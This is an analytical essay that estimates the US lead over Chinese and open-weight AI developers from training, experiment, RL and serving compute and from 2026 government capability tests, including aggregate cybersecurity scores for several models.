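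GPT-5's lead over Kimi K2.5 is an example of how the correction changes an estimate. Epoch AI's table of notable models leaves out GPT-5, but the data behind its newer comparison of open and closed models list GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. The ratio between these figures is 11, which is a lead of 19 months at 4.5-fold annual growth. It isn't clear how much RL compute either figure includes. If they include none, the largest correction, a factor of 2.7, would put the true ratio anywhere from 4 to 31 and the lead anywhere from 11 to 27 months.

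So RL alone probably couldn't erase a lead that large. The uncertainty in the two estimates is a bigger problem. Epoch AI grades the GPT-5 figure "Speculative" and the Kimi figure "Likely", which gives their ratio a 90% margin of about a factor of 60.

### When one rival runs more experiments

OpenAI's estimated compute lead over MiniMax depends heavily on whether spending on experiments is included. Denain and Wu's shares imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs and MiniMax about $32 million, a ratio of 15. Their total R&D compute spending was $5 billion and $141 million, a ratio of 35. If only the final runs are visible, OpenAI's hidden spending was 9.4 times its visible spending and MiniMax's was 3.4 times, so including hidden spending multiplies the estimated lead by 10.4 ÷ 4.4, or about 2.4.

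The correction adds six to seven months to OpenAI's lead if compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year. But these ratios compare spending, which grows more slowly than the number of operations because chips get cheaper. If MiniMax's spending tripled every year, as OpenAI's has recently, the correction would add about nine months.

The figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's are for calendar year 2024, while MiniMax's are for October 2024 to September 2025, nine months later. If OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose smoothly from 2024 to 2025, it was around $7.8 billion in MiniMax's period, and the ratio was about 55 instead of 35.

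The ratio of final runs is harder to adjust because GPT-4.5, which accounts for most of the $480 million, came out in February 2025 and so belongs in both periods. OpenAI's spending on final runs may therefore have risen less between them than its R&D spending did. In that case, the correction for matching periods is larger than 2.4.

MiniMax's video model has the opposite effect. Leaving out the cost of training the Hailuo family, but not its experiments, lowers the correction to 1.3. Removing a third of MiniMax's R&D compute as well, to match Hailuo's share of revenue, gives 1.9. The data support a correction in OpenAI's favor, but its size depends on how much MiniMax spent on video experiments, which the company hasn't disclosed.

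### The case that hidden compute widens the lead

People who expect hidden compute to favor the leader usually reason like this:

1. The leader has more chips than its rival.
2. It can use the chips it doesn't need for pretraining or customers to run RL and experiments.
3. RL and experiments produce better models.
4. The leader is therefore further ahead than its visible training runs suggest.

Having more chips doesn't by itself mean that a leader is further ahead than its visible compute suggests. If a leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and divides them the same way, it has ten times as much visible compute and ten times as much hidden compute, so the correction factor is 1 and the estimated lead doesn't change. The lead is larger than estimated only if the leader's ratio of hidden to visible compute is higher than its rival's.

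OpenAI's recent history fits that requirement. It used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's while its R&D spending rose, so the hidden multiple must have grown. The comparison with MiniMax also fits, but the one with Z.ai doesn't, because Z.ai spent about the same share on final runs as OpenAI did.

Followers can also hide a lot of compute in RL. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier. Counting only pretraining operations would give both models the same compute, even though Z.ai trained the newer one further. China's many H20 chips are also much better suited to generating rollouts than their rated arithmetic speed implies.

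There is reasonable evidence that RL improves models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. It places the acceleration in April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier RL. However, OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until that September, and the acceleration appears in October on a separate benchmark run by METR.

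The size of the benefit is less certain. If Ord is right that returns to RL are low, a correction of 2.7 in total compute would overstate the change in what the models can do. However, Epoch AI thinks better methods have probably raised those returns.

### The case that hidden compute narrows the lead

The opposite argument starts from what leaders have to do with their chips:

1. A leader has more customers, so it uses more of its compute for serving.
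2. A follower can copy what the leader discovered and skip many of the experiments.
3. The compute that improves each rival's models therefore differs less than their totals do.

The claim about customers holds for some pairs of companies. OpenAI put about 55% of its 2025 compute spending into R&D, while Z.ai put in 95% in the first half of that year. Counting only R&D would cut OpenAI's lead in compute spending over Z.ai by about 40%, which equals six months of growth in Z.ai's spending if that spending triples each year. Releasing open weights also helps followers, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips.

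Copying is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because developers can train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones (distillation). A follower a year behind can therefore offer the same capability much more cheaply. But Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

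A White House memo from April 2026 said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) argues that this is no longer consistently true. His counterexample is the cybersecurity performance of Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which was allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Government tests only partly support his example. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the next version, GLM-5.2, and found its cybersecurity skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, the alleged original. This shows that a follower can reach the level of a model it may have copied, but the match was found one version later, after the leader had released stronger models.

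Copying also can't explain how a follower would overtake the leader. It saves experiments on problems that someone else has already solved, so it helps less as the follower gets closer to the frontier.

### The case that hidden compute hardly matters

There is a simpler response to the whole problem:

1. A lead matters because of what the leader's models can do.
2. Tests measure what models can do.
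3. Anyone with the test results can therefore ignore compute.

This is right for some questions. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into a corporate network should test the model, and knowing its training compute would add little.

However, tests cover only the models that testers can use, and they measure only current ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) contrasts the usual, backward-looking capability gap with a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. That time depends partly on how much compute the follower will have.

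Two countries whose models get the same scores can also differ in power, because a country with seven times as many chips can run about seven times as many copies of the same model. scaling01 gives the example of an all-out war, in which having a million of the newest chips would matter even if both sides' models got the same scores.

Testers can partly address this by measuring cost. In April 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar capability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. But those costs come from the developers' prices, so they reflect profit margins as well as compute.

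### Does serving compute belong in a lead?

Counting only R&D compute, rather than all compute, makes little difference when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had 1.46 times as many H100 equivalents as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If each company divided its chips between R&D and other uses in the same proportions as its 2025 spending, the ratio for R&D alone was 1.3 to 1.6, depending on which estimate of OpenAI's split is right. The choice matters much more when comparing either company with one such as Z.ai, which had few customers.

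One reason to count serving chips is that a developer could move some of them to research. If OpenAI moved half of its serving chips, R&D would rise from 55% of its compute to about 78%, a 41% increase in R&D compute. That equals three months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. The same move would increase Z.ai's R&D compute by less than 3%.

Taking chips away from customers would be expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more than $5 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving. Diverting half of its serving chips would free up about $1.5 billion of compute but could cost about $8 billion of revenue, nearly as much as the company's entire compute bill for the period. A developer might accept that for a few weeks before an important training run, but probably not for a year.

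Serving compute should also count because it earns revenue, which pays for future chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That gap affects how many chips each side can buy next year, even if today's serving chips are never used for experiments.

Some serving chips aren't available for research at all. A developer may have promised capacity to its customers, and it doesn't control the chips a cloud partner uses to run its models.

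Contracts can also move compute from one rival to another. On the end-2025 estimates, Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 alone would raise its lead over SpaceX's AI lab from 1.9 to 4.1.

Finally, serving chips run AI workers, so nearly all of a country's inference capacity counts when estimating how much coding, research or military planning it could hand to AI. R&D compute is a better measure for predicting who will have the better model next year, with a modest allowance for serving chips that the developer could realistically move to R&D.

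### How far apart the models are

Tests in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese or open-weight models four to eight months behind the best US or closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

| Comparison | Period or model release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
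| Open and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, US government tests | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| GLM-5.2, UK government cybersecurity tests | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, general index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity index | August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

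According to Epoch AI, US developers made every frontier model on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 2023 through 2025.

The four-month figure for open models depends on a generous rule for deciding when they have caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which it had plausibly matched the closed frontier. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those samples. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

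The point gap suggests that six months is closer. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later.

CAISI uses a similar statistical method. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as:

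probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then fits all the abilities and difficulties to the results together, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's apparent lag behind US models varied fourfold with the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it was about level with US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which aren't public, it was about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. It scored 96% on one mathematics contest, where GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but only 44% on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

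CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Estimates of the lag for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, show a similar spread. scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index but 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The first estimate uses a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from early results.

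Kimi K3 clearly trailed the strongest US models in the cybersecurity tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

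It's unclear whether the cybersecurity gap is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. But in October, Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Some widely quoted figures are percentages instead of months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. A percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach the top score on a test, so it can fall even when the lag in months stays the same.

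### Why compute and test scores give different leads

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the US has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China's compute tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, it would reach the current US level in about 22 months. That is roughly three to five times the lag most tests show.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Models improve through better methods as well as more compute, so a follower with a fixed compute disadvantage catches up with the leader's old scores faster than with its old chip count. If methods become e times as efficient each year, and both rivals have the same methods:

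capability lead in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(compute growth × e)

Patel and Han's results imply that pretraining became about 1.9 times as efficient each year. With that value, a sevenfold compute ratio gives a capability lead of about 14 months. China would need a further 2.3- to 4-fold advantage to reduce its lag to the measured four to eight months.

Hidden RL could explain some of that advantage, since the correction for RL can reach 2.7, but only if Chinese developers did much more RL relative to their visible compute than US developers did. Copying could also explain it, and so could differences in how the two countries use their chips, because much US compute runs cloud services, recommendation systems and other work that doesn't improve frontier models. The test scores can't separate these explanations.

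Timing adds another complication, because the scores from mid-2026 partly reflect the chips that each side had in 2025.

If leaders hold back more unreleased models than followers do, the measured gap is too small. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch AI's index at about 161 and dates the release of Claude Fable 5, which scored 160, to June. Anthropic therefore had a model roughly as strong as Fable 5 in-house for three and a half months before Fable 5's general release. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the US could add another month to the true gap.

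The projected gap is longer. Based on each lab's trend, scaling01 projects that Moonshot and Z.ai will both match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gives March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. These projections extrapolate from past scores and don't account for compute, so a change in US or Chinese chip supply could make them wrong.
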